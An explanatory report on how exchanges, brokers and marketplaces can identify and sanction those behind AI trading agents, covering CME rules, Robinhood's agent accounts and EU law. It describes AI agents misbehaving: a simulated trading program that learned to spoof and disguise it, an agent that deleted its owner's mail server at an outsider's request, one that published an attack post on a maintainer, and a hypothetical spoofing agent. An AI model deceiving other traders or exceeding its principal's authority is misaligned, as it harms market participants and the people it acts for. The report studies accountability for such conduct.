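# Know-your-customer rules and sanctionable identity for AI agents on exchanges, platforms and marketplaces

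## AI agents, their principals and the venues whose rules they can break

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as placing an order, without anyone approving each step. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, distinguish agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from ordinary software, which cannot fill the gaps in a vague instruction. A broker's computers have long been able to carry out "sell at $40", but "make this money grow" leaves open what to trade, when and how. US brokerage firms have begun to explore agents that analyse a market, form a strategy and execute the trades, according to *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert's report for FINRA, the industry's self-regulator. One risk it lists is that an agent may go beyond what its user authorised or intended.

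Agents now trade, shop and hold accounts on exchanges, marketplaces and platforms. These are all venues, meaning that they have their own rules and can penalise whoever breaks them. The penalties are mostly fines, suspensions and expulsions, which were designed for rule-breakers with a name, some property and a wish to stay in business. An agent is not a legal entity and has no property of its own, and its operator can easily copy, delete or replace it. A venue that catches an agent breaking the rules therefore has to find a person or company behind it whom a penalty would hurt. Account records sometimes identify one immediately, but in other cases nobody can find one.

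### Who stands behind an agent

The principal is the person or company that gave the agent its task and that the agent acts for. The operator runs the agent and controls its instructions, tools and accounts. The principal is often also the operator, but a business can pay another firm to run an agent for it. The developer built the model or the agent product. There is no equivalent of the developer when a human agent acts for a principal. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes the developer as a third person in the room, because the developer decides what the agent is capable of doing. An intermediary is a broker, payment firm or similar body through which a customer reaches a venue.

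One company can fill all these roles. Suppose a firm runs an online marketplace, sells its own goods there, and trains a model on which it builds an agent to set its prices. The firm is then principal, operator, developer and venue, and it needs no intermediary. The responsible party is easy to identify, but if the agent breaks the marketplace's rule on misleading discounts, only the firm can impose the marketplace's penalty, and it would have to impose it on itself.

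At the other extreme, five parties each hold one role. Robinhood (2026), a US retail broker, announced in May that customers could connect an outside agent to a separate account for that agent. Suppose a customer subscribes to a trading agent that a small software firm hosts and instructs. The agent runs on a model owned by an AI company that does not know of the customer. Robinhood passes on the agent's order, which is matched with a seller on a stock exchange. The customer, software firm, AI company, broker and exchange each see only part of what happened. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* also advertises the broker's own agents alongside outside ones. If a customer picks one of Robinhood's agents, Robinhood is both broker and operator.

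In LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), lawyers at the firm Husch Blackwell expect developers, platforms and users to dispute who is responsible when an agent does harm. They compare this to the dispute over whether people who write cryptocurrency protocols are responsible for what others do with them, which years of litigation did not definitively settle. The person whose words lead an agent to commit a breach may also hold none of the five roles. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request and without the owner's knowledge.

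### What a venue can take away

Three sets of rules together cover most of what venues and their regulators do to rule-breakers. CME Group's *Enforcement of Rules* governs discipline at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, a futures exchange. FINRA's *8310. Sanctions for Violation of the Rules* applies to US brokers and the people who work for them. Amazon's seller agreement binds the businesses that sell on its US site, and the entries below follow the agreement's early 2025 text.

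| Sanction | What it takes from the person punished | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Censure | Good standing, but neither money nor access | FINRA |
| Fine | Money, whether or not the breach was profitable | CME Group (up to $5 million per violation), FINRA |
| Disgorgement, or repayment of gains | The benefit of the breach, including unrealised profits and avoided losses | CME Group |
| Restitution | Money, which goes to those whom the breach damaged | CME Group |
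| Withheld payments | Sales proceeds that the venue already holds, for a time or for good | Amazon |
| Restriction or suspension | Access for a period, and the income it would have brought | CME Group, FINRA, Amazon |
| Expulsion, termination or bar | Membership, the account, or the right to work for any member firm | CME Group, FINRA, Amazon |

CME Group's disciplinary panels can also order a trader to sell off positions, post more collateral or stay under a position limit. These orders limit future losses more than they punish. CME's chief regulatory officer can immediately bar a party from the markets for an initial period of up to 60 days, with a hearing available only afterwards. This power may matter more than the size of any fine when the trader is software that can place and cancel orders all night.

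Fines are usually far below the maximum. Cornerstone Research's *Trends in CME Disciplinary Notices* counted 846 notices from 2018 to 2024 and found a median fine of $40,000. Spoofing was the most frequently cited violation, with 204 references. It means placing orders to mislead other traders, with the intent to cancel them before anyone fills them.

The sanctions also differ in how much the venue has to know about whoever it penalizes. To collect a fine, it must find someone and make them pay. A marketplace that withholds a seller's proceeds already holds the money, so the penalty works even if the seller gave a false name, but it can't exceed the seller's balance.

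### When an identity is sanctionable

No settled definition says when an agent's identity is good enough for punishment to work. In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged schemes for agent identity and accountability to be at an early stage, too early to tell whether they would prove practical at scale. NIST, the US standards institute, named agent identity as a priority area for standards only in February 2026, according to *Agents of Chaos*. What follows is therefore a working definition. An identity is sanctionable when

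1. someone can attribute the breach to it;
2. someone stands behind it whom the venue, a regulator or a court can reach;
3. its holder cannot shed it cheaply;
4. its holder has something to lose.

Attribution is the part engineers have worked on most. Chan and colleagues describe "identity binding", which means authenticating a legal identity and then linking it to the agent or its actions. They compare this to the way licence plates and registries connect cars to drivers. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when someone has a claim, much as internet providers hand over subscriber details in a criminal investigation. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses "thin identity" for the tie between an agent's action and a human principal, and "thick identity" for distinguishing one agent from another as a lasting unit with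 stable goals. Thick identity matters if a penalty is to fall on the agent itself.

Financial firms already reach people through know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require them to establish and verify who their customers are. If the customer is a company, the firm may also have to look for the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company or the account. A verified name may not be enough to reach the principal, who, as Arbel and colleagues point out, may be dead, hard to locate or outside the court's jurisdiction. Venues can partly solve this by contract. Under CME Group's Rule 418, anyone who initiates a trade, directly or through an intermediary, consents to the exchange's jurisdiction, as does anyone for whose benefit the trade takes place. The exchange may therefore punish a customer it has never dealt with, but the customer may still not respond.

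The condition that an identity be hard to shed is easy to overlook because people meet it without trying. Changing one's face, fingerprints and acquaintances to escape a ban is difficult and expensive. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call this "identity friction" in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They argue that it disappears for AI agents, so any institution that wants to hold agents accountable has to rebuild it artificially.

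A sanction can threaten a party's money, goods, licence or future business. A principal with too few reachable assets to pay what is owed is judgment-proof, so a fine cannot be collected in full. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Salib and Goldstein that sanctions cannot threaten an AI without property rights because it has nothing to lose.

An identity that meets three of the conditions can still fail as a target for sanctions. A venue may know which customer broke the rules, but the customer may have no money to pay a penalty, or may have money but be impossible to find. The conditions can partly substitute for one another, however. A venue that holds a customer's deposit has less need to be able to reach the customer, for penalties up to the size of the deposit.

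Authentication and attribution both get confused with sanctionable identity. Authentication proves that a key or account is the same one as before, but it does not reveal who holds it. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) records a case in which authentication was of little use. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun, using an account on the code-sharing site GitHub, offered a change to the Python library matplotlib. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected it, and the agent published a long post attacking him. Anyone could trace the code and the comments to one account. The operator eventually came forward, but anonymously, and explained that they had switched between models from several providers so that no single company saw everything the agent did. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account went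 quiet, but the operator faced no penalty. Attribution was also uncertain. Shambaugh put the probability that the agent wrote the post without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved it at 20%, and that there was no agent at all at 5%.

Reputation is a record of past conduct that others consult before they deal with someone, and it can give its holder something to lose. A seller with ten thousand good reviews under an invented name will be reluctant to risk them, even though nobody could find the seller to serve a fine. A first-time customer whose passport a broker has checked has no reputation there but cannot hide from the broker.

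### A $5,000 account

An imaginary case illustrates the four conditions. A customer puts $5,000 in a brokerage account reserved for an agent and tells the agent to maximise profit. The agent picks a thinly traded share priced at about $2.00. It buys 1,000 shares for $2,000, then posts bids for 1,500 more just below the market price. Other traders see what looks like demand and raise their own bids to $2.04. The agent sells its 1,000 shares for $2,040, a gain of $40, and withdraws the 1,500 bids. It repeats this each time the price drifts back, and after fifty rounds it has gained $2,000. The broker notices the pattern, closes the account and pays out the $7,000 balance. The customer can then open another account and connect the same agent.

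*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a market simulation in which a trading program, trained by trial and reward only to maximise profit, learned to spoof when it could place and cancel orders at set prices. In another simulation, a model that generated orders learned to spoof and to disguise this as legitimate market making, which means standing ready to buy and sell. These were research programs in artificial markets, and real traders may be harder to fool repeatedly. Still, the experiments suggest that an instruction to maximise profit can lead an agent to deceive other traders even if nobody told it to.

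The broker can attribute the conduct because it knows whose account it is, and the customer keeps that account for the agent alone. The order log shows every bid and withdrawal, but it is less clear whether it shows a breach. US law defines spoofing in the futures markets by intent to cancel, and according to LexBlog, it is unclear who, if anyone, has the required state of mind when an autonomous agent makes the decisions. The log also won't show whether the customer hoped the agent would do something like this, or whether the agent's operator wrote the tactic into its instructions.

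Reach holds too, provided that the broker checked the customer's identity properly and that the customer lives somewhere a court would enforce a penalty.

The condition about shedding fails because the broker sanctioned the account, which the customer can easily replace. A legal identity is much harder to change. If the broker had barred the customer by name, and other brokers had known of the bar and honoured it, the condition would have been met.

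The customer also has something to lose, but has lost almost none of it. Closing the account took away a convenience, but the customer kept the $2,000. Disgorgement would have returned the customer to $5,000, and adding a fine would have made the venture a loss. Neither penalty would be effective against a customer who had already spent the money and owned little else.

Few of the conditions hold when the agent is the culprit. The log may show which software sent the orders, but the software has no address and no money, and the account that the broker closed belonged to the customer.

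Copying makes an identity easier to abandon, since a sanctioned agent can potentially clone itself and acquire new credentials, as Leibo and colleagues warn. Deletion makes a breach harder to attribute and leaves no agent to punish. In the imaginary case that opens Arbel and colleagues' article, federal investigators ask about an intrusion months after some of the agents involved have ceased to exist. Sub-agents, which an agent creates to do part of its task, make it harder to trace a breach back to a principal. Under current arrangements, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent can create them with no registration and no record of the authority under which each one acts.

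## Who is liable when an agent breaks an exchange's rules

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) has fined firms over the conduct of their trading software for more than a decade, mostly by relying on the duty to supervise. The more obvious argument for punishing a customer whose money an agent was trading is that the customer agreed to the exchange's rules and the agent was acting for the customer, so the agent's breach was the customer's breach. At CME, each step of that argument depends on a separate rule other than the duty to supervise, and some steps are weaker than they look.

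Suppose the customer with the $5,000 account had traded futures instead of shares, and the agent had posted bids in a CME contract and withdrawn them before anyone could fill them. To hold the customer liable for what the agent did, CME would have to show that

1. its rules bind the customer;
2. the software counts as the customer's agent;
3. the software acted within the scope of its role;
4. what the software did was a breach.

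### Consent to the rules

CME could easily show that its rules bind the customer. Rule 418 binds the beneficiary of a trade as well as its initiator, so it doesn't matter whether the customer or the agent "initiated" the order. CME Group also treats everyone covered by Rule 418 as a "Member" for disciplinary purposes, and deems members to know all its rules. A retail customer can therefore break rules they have never heard of. They must also cooperate with investigations, and giving incomplete answers or taking more than 10 days to produce records CME's staff request is a separate offence.

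Brokers that charge a commission or fee on trades also consent to the rules. A software firm that hosts an agent and sends its orders probably initiates trades, so Rule 418 would cover it too. The model's developer is probably outside the rule if it only sells access to the model, since it neither places the trades nor earns a commission on them.

### Whether software can be an agent

Under Rule 433, a party is strictly liable, meaning liable regardless of fault or intent, for what any "official, agent or other Person" does for it within the scope of their employment or office. The wording closely follows section 2(a)(1)(B) of the Commodity Exchange Act, the main US statute on futures trading. Cadwalader's *Risk Desk Editor Examines "Strict Liability" Rules Of The CME* (2016), the law firm's summary of an analysis by editor John Sodergreen, notes that lawyers have long read the statute as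 imposing strict liability.

The wording of Rule 433 suits human agents but fits software badly. "Or other Person" implies that the official and the agent are persons too, and the Act's definition of a person lists individuals, associations, partnerships, corporations and trusts. The rule also refers to the agent's employment or office, and a program has neither. Rule 433 holds agents responsible for their own acts as well, so CME can punish both the agent and the party it acted for, but punishing a program would be pointless.

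CME's regulatory staff nevertheless call trading software an agent. In *Supervisory Responsibilities for Employees* (CME Group advisory RA1517-5, 2015), they reminded firms that failing to supervise an agent is an offence under Rule 432.W, and added that agents "include any automated trading systems". Their next sentence concerned strict liability for agents under Rule 433. A National Law Review commentary concluded from the two sentences together that a firm is strictly liable for its automated system's actions. According to Cadwalader's summary, Sodergreen concluded only that firms could be strictly liable for *failing to supervise* manipulative or disruptive trading by their systems.

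These readings differ when the operator has been careful. If a firm tests an agent thoroughly and watches it all day, but the agent still breaks a rule, the firm is liable on the broad reading but may have a defence on the narrow one.

The current advisory, in force since July 2024, does not settle the matter. NYMEX's *Issuance of CME Group Market Regulation Advisory Notice RA2403-5 Concerning Supervisory Responsibilities* (2024) describes an automated system as the agent of whoever operates it. The description answers a question about Rule 432.W "and this Advisory Notice", and the notice also covers Rule 433. The narrow reading still seems safer, because software's status as an agent comes from staff guidance on supervision, which would not bind a court interpreting the statute. The CME cases against firms for their automated systems also support that reading, because none of the disciplinary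 notices that identify the rules broken lists Rule 433.

CME's Rule 575, which bans disruptive trading, applies to anyone who enters an order or causes one to be entered. A customer who starts a trading program arguably causes its orders in much the same way as one who enters orders by hand, so CME may not need to classify the software as an agent to hold the customer liable.

If a software firm runs the AI agent for the customer, there is also a legal person between the customer and the AI agent. NYMEX says staff may treat a party's outside vendors as that party's agents. The customer would then be responsible for the software firm, and the firm would have to supervise the software as its operator.

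It is easier to show that an agent acted within the scope of its role when its instructions were vague. An employer usually answers for an employee who does the job badly, and an agent told to make money grow is still doing that job when it spoofs. Liability is less clear if an outsider hijacks the agent with a planted message and makes it place orders that benefit the outsider. The customer could argue that those trades had nothing to do with the task. CME might reply that Rule 432.Y also makes it an offence to permit unauthorised use of its trading platform.

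### The duty to supervise

CME Rule 432.W makes it an offence for any party to fail to diligently supervise its employees and agents. The breach is the operator's own carelessness, so CME does not have to attribute intent to the software or decide whether its acts were legally the customer's. Failure to supervise was the second most cited violation, after spoofing, with 153 references between 2018 and 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *CME Group Disciplinary Notices Held Steady in 2024*.

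Under the 2024 advisory, diligence requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent breaches, detect them and correct their causes. The advisory lists failures for which CME has already disciplined firms, including deploying an untested system, deploying one with known faults, leaving one unattended, and restarting one after a malfunction without finding out what went wrong.

More sophisticated technology does not lower the standard. NYMEX says the operator needs a way to retrace the system's "decisions made or actions taken", whatever technology it uses. An AI agent's operator can log each order and each use of a tool, which should be enough to reconstruct the actions. Decisions are harder to reconstruct, because a model's written explanation may not match what produced the order. NYMEX's use of "or" may mean that retracing the actions is enough. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading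 Commission (CFTC), the federal futures regulator, consider firms bound by all its rules whether they built their AI or bought it, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *CFTC Advisory Cautions Firms to Remain Compliant When Deploying AI*.

Most of the cases concern malfunctions. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2015) records a $125,000 fine against Wolverine Trading, whose system sent the exchange over 27,000 requests to resend data because of an error in naming a log. CME tried to contact Wolverine, but the requests continued until the exchange closed all the firm's ports. The panel found that Wolverine's monitoring was too weak to detect or stop the requests.

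Another firm's case involved almost the same number of messages. According to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* on 303 Proprietary Trading, the firm's system sent over 27,000 resend messages in less than two seconds in May 2013. No one watching a screen could have intervened in time, so supervision at this speed has to include automatic limits.

In October 2019, Marquette Trading Partners deployed an untested system in lean hog futures, although its own policy required testing. The price had reached its daily maximum before the market opened, and the system kept entering orders for ten contracts at a time. Staff cancelled some of the orders by hand instead of switching the system off, and it entered identical ones again. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2021) reports that the firm was fined $35,000.

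In two other cases, problems persisted or came back. Port 22 noticed a fault during testing, deployed the system anyway, and did not adequately fix the fault for eight months after CME raised it. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2015) records a $55,000 penalty. WH Trading's system sent quotes with widening gaps between the buying and selling prices in 2022, 2024 and 2025. The firm agreed to pay $30,000, according to FX News Group's *WH Trading to pay $30k fine for alleged CME rule violations*.

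The closest precedent for a customer with an AI agent is probably CME Group's case against Chunyu Mao, an individual who was not a member of the exchange. From March 2020 to July 2022, Mao used an automated system to place orders at a later date and time. On several occasions the orders ran through many price levels and caused sharp movements and reversals in interest-rate, currency and livestock futures. According to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2024), the panel found that Mao had neither monitored the orders nor considered market conditions before the system placed them. Mao paid $20,000 and lost access to CME's markets for 30 business days. Agents attract retail customers because they can trade on their own, but leaving software to do so was a large part of Mao's offence.

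CME Group disciplined Hertshten Group, a firm that trades its own money, in February 2026 because the firm and analysts at its Indian subsidiary "messaged in a looping pattern with each other" before the market opened. The messages affected opening prices and set off circuit breakers, which are automatic pauses in trading. Exchange staff had to adjust prices after one such incident in July 2024 (CME Group, 2026). FX News Group's *CME Group fines prop trading firm Hertshten Group* reports two more incidents and a $95,000 fine. *Looping Messages Trigger CBOT Fine for Proprietary Trading Firm Hertshten Group* (Sikder, 2026) reports that $55,000 of the fine went to the Chicago Board of Trade, another CME Group exchange. The published findings mention no automated system, but the case shows that CME will punish a firm for failing to supervise several agents whose combined activity disrupts a market.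 The same reasoning could apply to AI agents that react to one another.

Mao settled, as did every firm in these automated-system cases whose penalty is given above, so nobody has tested in a contested hearing whether CME is right to call their software an agent.

### Whose name is on the order

CME's Rule 576 helps it find the responsible operator by requiring every order sent to Globex, its electronic trading platform, to carry an operator ID. CME Group's *CME Globex Operator ID Requirements* (2020) explains that an automated system's ID belongs to the person or team monitoring it at the time. The ID must change when a different team takes over for the night. Other traders cannot see the ID, but the clearing member, the firm that guarantees the trades financially, must be able to supply the operator's name immediately, or have its client do so, when CME asks.

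An agent that trades while its owner sleeps has no correct ID to use, because staff say a person who is neither operating nor monitoring a system should not be listed as its operator. In practice, the owner's ID would probably stay on the orders. That would itself be a breach, but it would let CME trace the orders to the owner.

The rule is less helpful for distinguishing one agent from another. One person may run any number of systems if they can monitor them effectively. If a trader runs fifty agents under one ID, CME can see who was responsible but not which agent placed the order. The Cboe Futures Exchange uses a separate ID for automated trading, but according to Trading Technologies' *CFE ATS Operator ID FAQ*, that ID also belongs to the individual running the strategy.

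CME charged Andrew Middlebrooks with letting an employee enter orders under his ID in 2021, and with lacking adequate procedures to stop employees from trading for themselves ahead of the firm's larger orders. He never answered the charges, so the panel treated them as admitted. FX News Group's *Trader to pay $100k fine for violations of CME rules* reports a fine of $100,000 and a suspension that lasts until five years after he pays it. A customer who lends an ID to somebody else's AI agent would create a similar problem, because the person named on the order would not be the one in control.

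### Spoofing when nobody intended it

A malfunction can be a breach even if nobody wanted it, but spoofing is harder to charge because it requires intent. Rule 575.A forbids entering an order with the intent, at the time of entry, to cancel it before execution. Rule 575.B forbids orders and other messages meant to mislead other traders. In the futures example, the customer told the agent to maximise profit and went to bed. The customer never intended to cancel anything, and it is doubtful that software can have intent in the legal sense. Even if Rule 433 covered software, it might not help, because an employer can be held responsible for an employee's act and the intent behind it, but software may have no intent to attribute to the customer.

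Older trading programs seldom raised this problem because someone had to write the tactic into the code. At the first US trial under the federal ban on spoofing, in 2015, a programmer testified that the futures trader Michael Coscia had asked for software that would place large orders as decoys, and the jury convicted Coscia. An operator who instructs an AI agent to use the same tactic is in much the same position as Coscia, unlike one who only instructs it to "maximise profit".

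CME Group's *Disruptive Practices Prohibited* (2026) explains that staff may infer intent if the conduct was more likely than not meant to produce a prohibited disruption. They consider, among other things, the size of the orders, how long they were open, and the trader's history of placing and cancelling them. Fifty rounds of the same pattern would be strong evidence against a human trader, who could hardly repeat it that often without knowing its effect. With an agent, the fifty rounds show that the bids worked by misleading others, and the agent may have written down a plan to do so. But they show very little about the intent of a customer who never looked at the order log.

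One approach is to hold the operator liable if they deployed the agent recklessly. CME Group's Rule 575.D covers reckless disregard for a message's effect on orderly trading. CME uses a court's definition of recklessness, which is conduct so far below ordinary care that it is very hard to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing, and ignorance is not a defence. CME found a breach of this rule in Mao's case.

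The argument for recklessness is fairly strong against a professional firm that tells an agent to maximise profit and does not limit cancellations, because trading programs in published simulations have already learned to spoof under such conditions. It is weaker against a retail customer who bought a well-known product and kept the default settings. Rule 575.A also still requires intent, and recklessness proves a different offence, that of disturbing the market. An agent that makes $40 a round may deceive a few traders without disturbing the market as a whole.

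A charge of failure to supervise does not require proof of intent. CME's disciplinary panels can also order a party to give up the benefit of a violation "whether by that party or another party", so the customer could lose the agent's profits as well as pay a fine. But under a failure-to-supervise charge, deliberate manipulation and poor monitoring are the same offence, and it fails against an operator who took reasonable care. If that operator's agent spoofs anyway and Rule 433 does not cover software, CME may have nobody to punish.

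Legislators or exchanges could close this gap with offences defined by their effects. CME already has rules close to this. One bars traders from entering an order unless they could meet the resulting obligations if it filled completely. Sikder reports that CME fined Tanius Technology $150,000 for oversized orders in Treasury futures that the firm could not immediately cover. CME staff may also treat an order as a breach because its size distorted a settlement price. A panel can largely decide such cases from account balances and the order book.

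The main objection to an offence based on effects is that honest trading can have the same effects as spoofing. A trader who withdraws bids after bad news leaves others just as mistaken about demand as a spoofer does. CME permits such cancellations when the trader placed the order in good faith and then saw circumstances change, so the distinction depends on the trader's reasons. Such an offence would need a similar exception, and the operator of an AI agent would have to explain why the agent cancelled. This seems a reasonable burden for a professional firm, which controls the agent and keeps its logs, but a retail customer may have neither the logs nor the knowledge to interpret them.

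### The European approach

European Union regulators can already impose administrative penalties for misleading orders without proving intent, although a parallel directive on criminal penalties requires proof of intent. Under Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation, manipulation includes placing orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Whoever placed the orders can avoid liability by establishing that they had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. If the agent in the example had traded on a European exchange, the regulator could have relied on the misleading bids and left the customer to justify them.

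In the EU, investment firms and trading venues must keep order records with a code for the person or algorithm responsible for a decision within the firm. In transaction reports, each set of code or trading strategy needs its own identifier, which the firm must use consistently. A regulator investigating a firm with fifty agents can then tell which one made the decision, which CME's operator ID may not reveal. The identifier doesn't make it possible to punish the algorithm, and any penalty still falls on the firm or its staff.

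These identifiers suit programs that change only when the firm changes them. If a developer updates the model behind an agent, the agent may trade differently even though the firm has not changed its own code. It is unclear whether the firm should assign a new identifier when this happens. If it keeps the old one, one record could cover two quite different ways of trading.

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, requires firms that trade using algorithms to test and monitor them. More detailed rules require these firms to have a way to cancel all their open orders at once. These duties mostly don't apply to a retail customer using an agent, because they fall on investment firms. But a firm that gives clients direct electronic access to a venue is responsible for ensuring that they follow the venue's rules.

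### What brokers and clearing firms owe

CME expects less of the firms through which customers trade. According to CME staff cited in the National Law Review, a member firm is not strictly liable for an automated system that its customer operates, because supervising the system is the customer's job. The 2024 advisory does not require brokers to monitor their customers' trading. But once a broker has notice that a customer may have broken a rule, the broker must take reasonable measures to prevent violations.

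Clearing members carry more of the financial risk. Rule 574, in CME's *Trading Qualifications and Practices*, requires a clearing member to guarantee each connection to Globex and accept financial responsibility for all activity through it. The clearing member therefore has to cover any losses from an agent's trading that the customer cannot pay. This gives clearing members a reason to restrict agents that might lose money, but less reason to stop an agent that spoofs profitably.

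US stockbrokers have a stricter duty under Rule 15c3-5, the market-access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. A broker with access to an exchange must have controls that block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits or appear to be errors. It must also have controls reasonably designed to ensure compliance with regulatory requirements. The broker generally has to keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so it cannot rely solely on a customer's promise that an agent is safe.

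The SEC first enforced the rule in 2013, when Knight Capital, a large broker, paid a $12 million penalty. A faulty deployment the year before had caused Knight's software to send millions of orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Pre-trade limits are well suited to stopping runaway orders like these. They would probably miss the bids in the $5,000 example, because each was small, affordable and unremarkable on its own, so the broker would have to find the pattern through surveillance.

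### Stopping the trading first

Deciding who is liable can take years. The Middlebrooks decision came three years after the conduct, and Marquette settled about twenty months after its system failed. Rule 413 lets CME act sooner by barring a party immediately, if its chief regulatory officer has substantial reasons to believe that the exchange needs immediate protection. The party can request a hearing within 10 business days, but the request does not suspend the bar.

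The officer can extend the initial 60 days once, for up to another 60. After that, CME needs the party's agreement or emergency action by a disciplinary panel. Clearing members must cut off a person's access to Globex if CME determines that the person has broken its rules. CME's decision doesn't determine whether other exchanges would also refuse the customer.

The order applies to a party, so it should stop every agent that party runs on CME, including copies of the one that caused the trouble. To apply it, CME must know who the party is. When Wolverine did not respond in time, the exchange closed Wolverine's ports, which stopped the messages regardless of who was to blame. But an unidentified customer could try to reconnect the same agent through another firm.

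## Brokers and prediction markets that admit customers' agents

Retail customers must trade on a stock exchange through a broker, which checks who they are, passes on their orders and can close their accounts. If a customer's AI agent breaks a rule, the broker has the first chance to notice and stop it. Robinhood has gone further than other US brokers in admitting agents. Its terms make customers responsible for whatever their agents do, though a broker can pass on only part of its responsibility this way.

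### Robinhood's agent accounts

Robinhood launched its accounts for outside agents on 27 May 2026, as a beta limited to shares. An agent connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents use outside apps and services. The customer gives an AI product such as Claude or ChatGPT the address of Robinhood's server, logs in to authorise the connection, and opens the agent's account. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* requires the customer to already have a main account in good standing. Robinhood therefore knows whose agent is connecting, though it may know very little about the agent.

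The agent can trade only with the money in its own account, but it can read the positions, balances and order history in all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Suppose the customer holds 10,000 shares of a thinly traded company in the main account. The agent could post misleading bids from its own account to push up the price, and the customer could then sell them at a profit. If Robinhood froze only the agent's account, it would miss most of the gain. Separate accounts limit what a customer can lose through an agent, but they don't limit the harm to other traders in the same way.

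Customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, according to The Information. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) gives a later company figure of over 150,000 customers by the end of September. In October, Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that these accounts held more than $250 million, according to a translated transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is roughly $1,700 per customer, or less if many more had joined since September. The median CME fine of $40,000 is more than twenty times that, so a broker could collect only a small part of such a fine from an account of that size.

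At the end of September Robinhood also began offering its own agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. The customer names the agent, picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and gives it instructions in plain English. Roberts described instructions as simple as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". He also described "Loops", in which an agent can search for opportunities all night. Customers can cap how much the agent trades at a time or require it to ask before each trade. With Robinhood's Cortex assistant, by contrast, the customer has to press the final confirmation button on every order.

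### Losses, penalties and prevention

Robinhood customers who connect an outside agent accept that "You assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". Robinhood also says it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit these agents. The terms do not separate who bears a loss, who answers to the regulator, and who has to prevent a breach.

A contract can mostly settle who bears a loss, but only between its parties. If an agent misreads an instruction and buys the wrong share, the customer has agreed to pay for the mistake. The traders who overpaid because of the agent's misleading bids in the $5,000 example made no such agreement. They could still sue whoever deceived them, if they could find out who it was and prove intent.

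The customer's agreement with Robinhood has little bearing on who answers to the regulator. FINRA cannot fine the customer, because its rules bind only brokers and the people who work for them. Stock exchanges likewise discipline their members, whereas CME can also punish customers. A retail customer who manipulates a share price answers to the SEC or, in a criminal case, to prosecutors. Neither is likely to bring a case over $2,000. The most likely penalty is therefore that the broker closes the customer's account, which it can do without proving anything in court.

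Robinhood can't use its terms to escape its duty to prevent breaches. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement to waive compliance with the Act, the SEC's rules or the rules of a self-regulator such as FINRA. The market-access rule still covers the orders a broker sends to an exchange, and FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a reasonably designed system of supervision, so Robinhood must supervise the orders even though it may decline to supervise the agent.

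In March 2025 FINRA fined two Robinhood companies a total of $26 million, partly because their anti-money-laundering programmes had failed to detect or report customers' manipulative trades. The customers' own responsibility for those trades did not excuse the companies, and there is little reason to think it would if the customers had delegated their trading to software.

### An agent the customer built

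Suppose a customer writes a trading agent at home, runs it on an AI company's model, and connects it to Robinhood. The customer is both principal and operator. They wrote the instructions and can read the agent's logs, and nobody else knows what they asked it to do. If the agent trades badly, it seems fair for the customer to bear the loss, as the terms require.

The customer is also the obvious person to hold responsible for a breach, though intent may be hard to prove. Robinhood advertises that its support staff can review "exactly what you asked the agent to do" if a trade looks wrong. With a home-built agent, however, Robinhood probably sees only the requests that reach its server. The main evidence of intent, the conversation in which the customer told the agent to maximise profit or to spoof, would be on the customer's computer or with the AI company.

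Robinhood still knows which accounts belong to agents, unlike a broker whose customers secretly run bots through ordinary accounts. It could limit how many orders each agent account may cancel in an hour, or look more closely at its trades in thinly traded shares. Neither control would require knowing how the agent works, but the cancellation limit would also restrict some honest strategies that involve many cancellations.

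Stolen credentials complicate even this fairly simple case. FINRA has seen a notable increase in account takeovers, in which criminals use hijacked accounts to push up the prices of small companies' shares, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). An agent's connection gives criminals another way to take over an account. If someone hijacked that connection, the orders would still come from the customer's account, and the customer would have to show that neither they nor their agent had sent them.

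### An agent the broker supplied

Making the customer solely responsible is much harder to justify when Robinhood supplies the agent. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the product before its release, describes an agent that combines an outside company's model with Robinhood's tools, skills and memory. Robinhood operates the platform around the model and logs the prompts, the output and the agent's actions, while the customer sets the goals. Robinhood and the customer therefore share the operator's role, and Robinhood seems to have the larger part.

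The testing agreement nevertheless makes the user responsible for spoofing and other manipulation, "regardless of whether you intended it". The terms for ordinary customers may differ. Robinhood's *Disclosure Library* lists no separate agreement for agents, but Robinhood updated its main customer agreement on 30 September, as the agents were becoming available. A clause like this could give Robinhood grounds to close an account, but a regulator accusing the customer of spoofing would still have to prove whatever intent the law requires.

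Even who bears the loss is less settled here. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, a broker that recommends a trade to a retail customer must act in that customer's best interest. According to Roberts, Robinhood's position is that hosting agents is not financial advice and that acting on an agent's suggestion is like asking the internet or a friend. That is plausible for "Buy $200 of Ford stock", where the customer has already chosen, but less so when an agent that knows the customer's holdings picks a share and asks for approval to buy it. The SEC has said that the more closely a broker tailors a communication to an individual, the more likely it is to be a recommendation.

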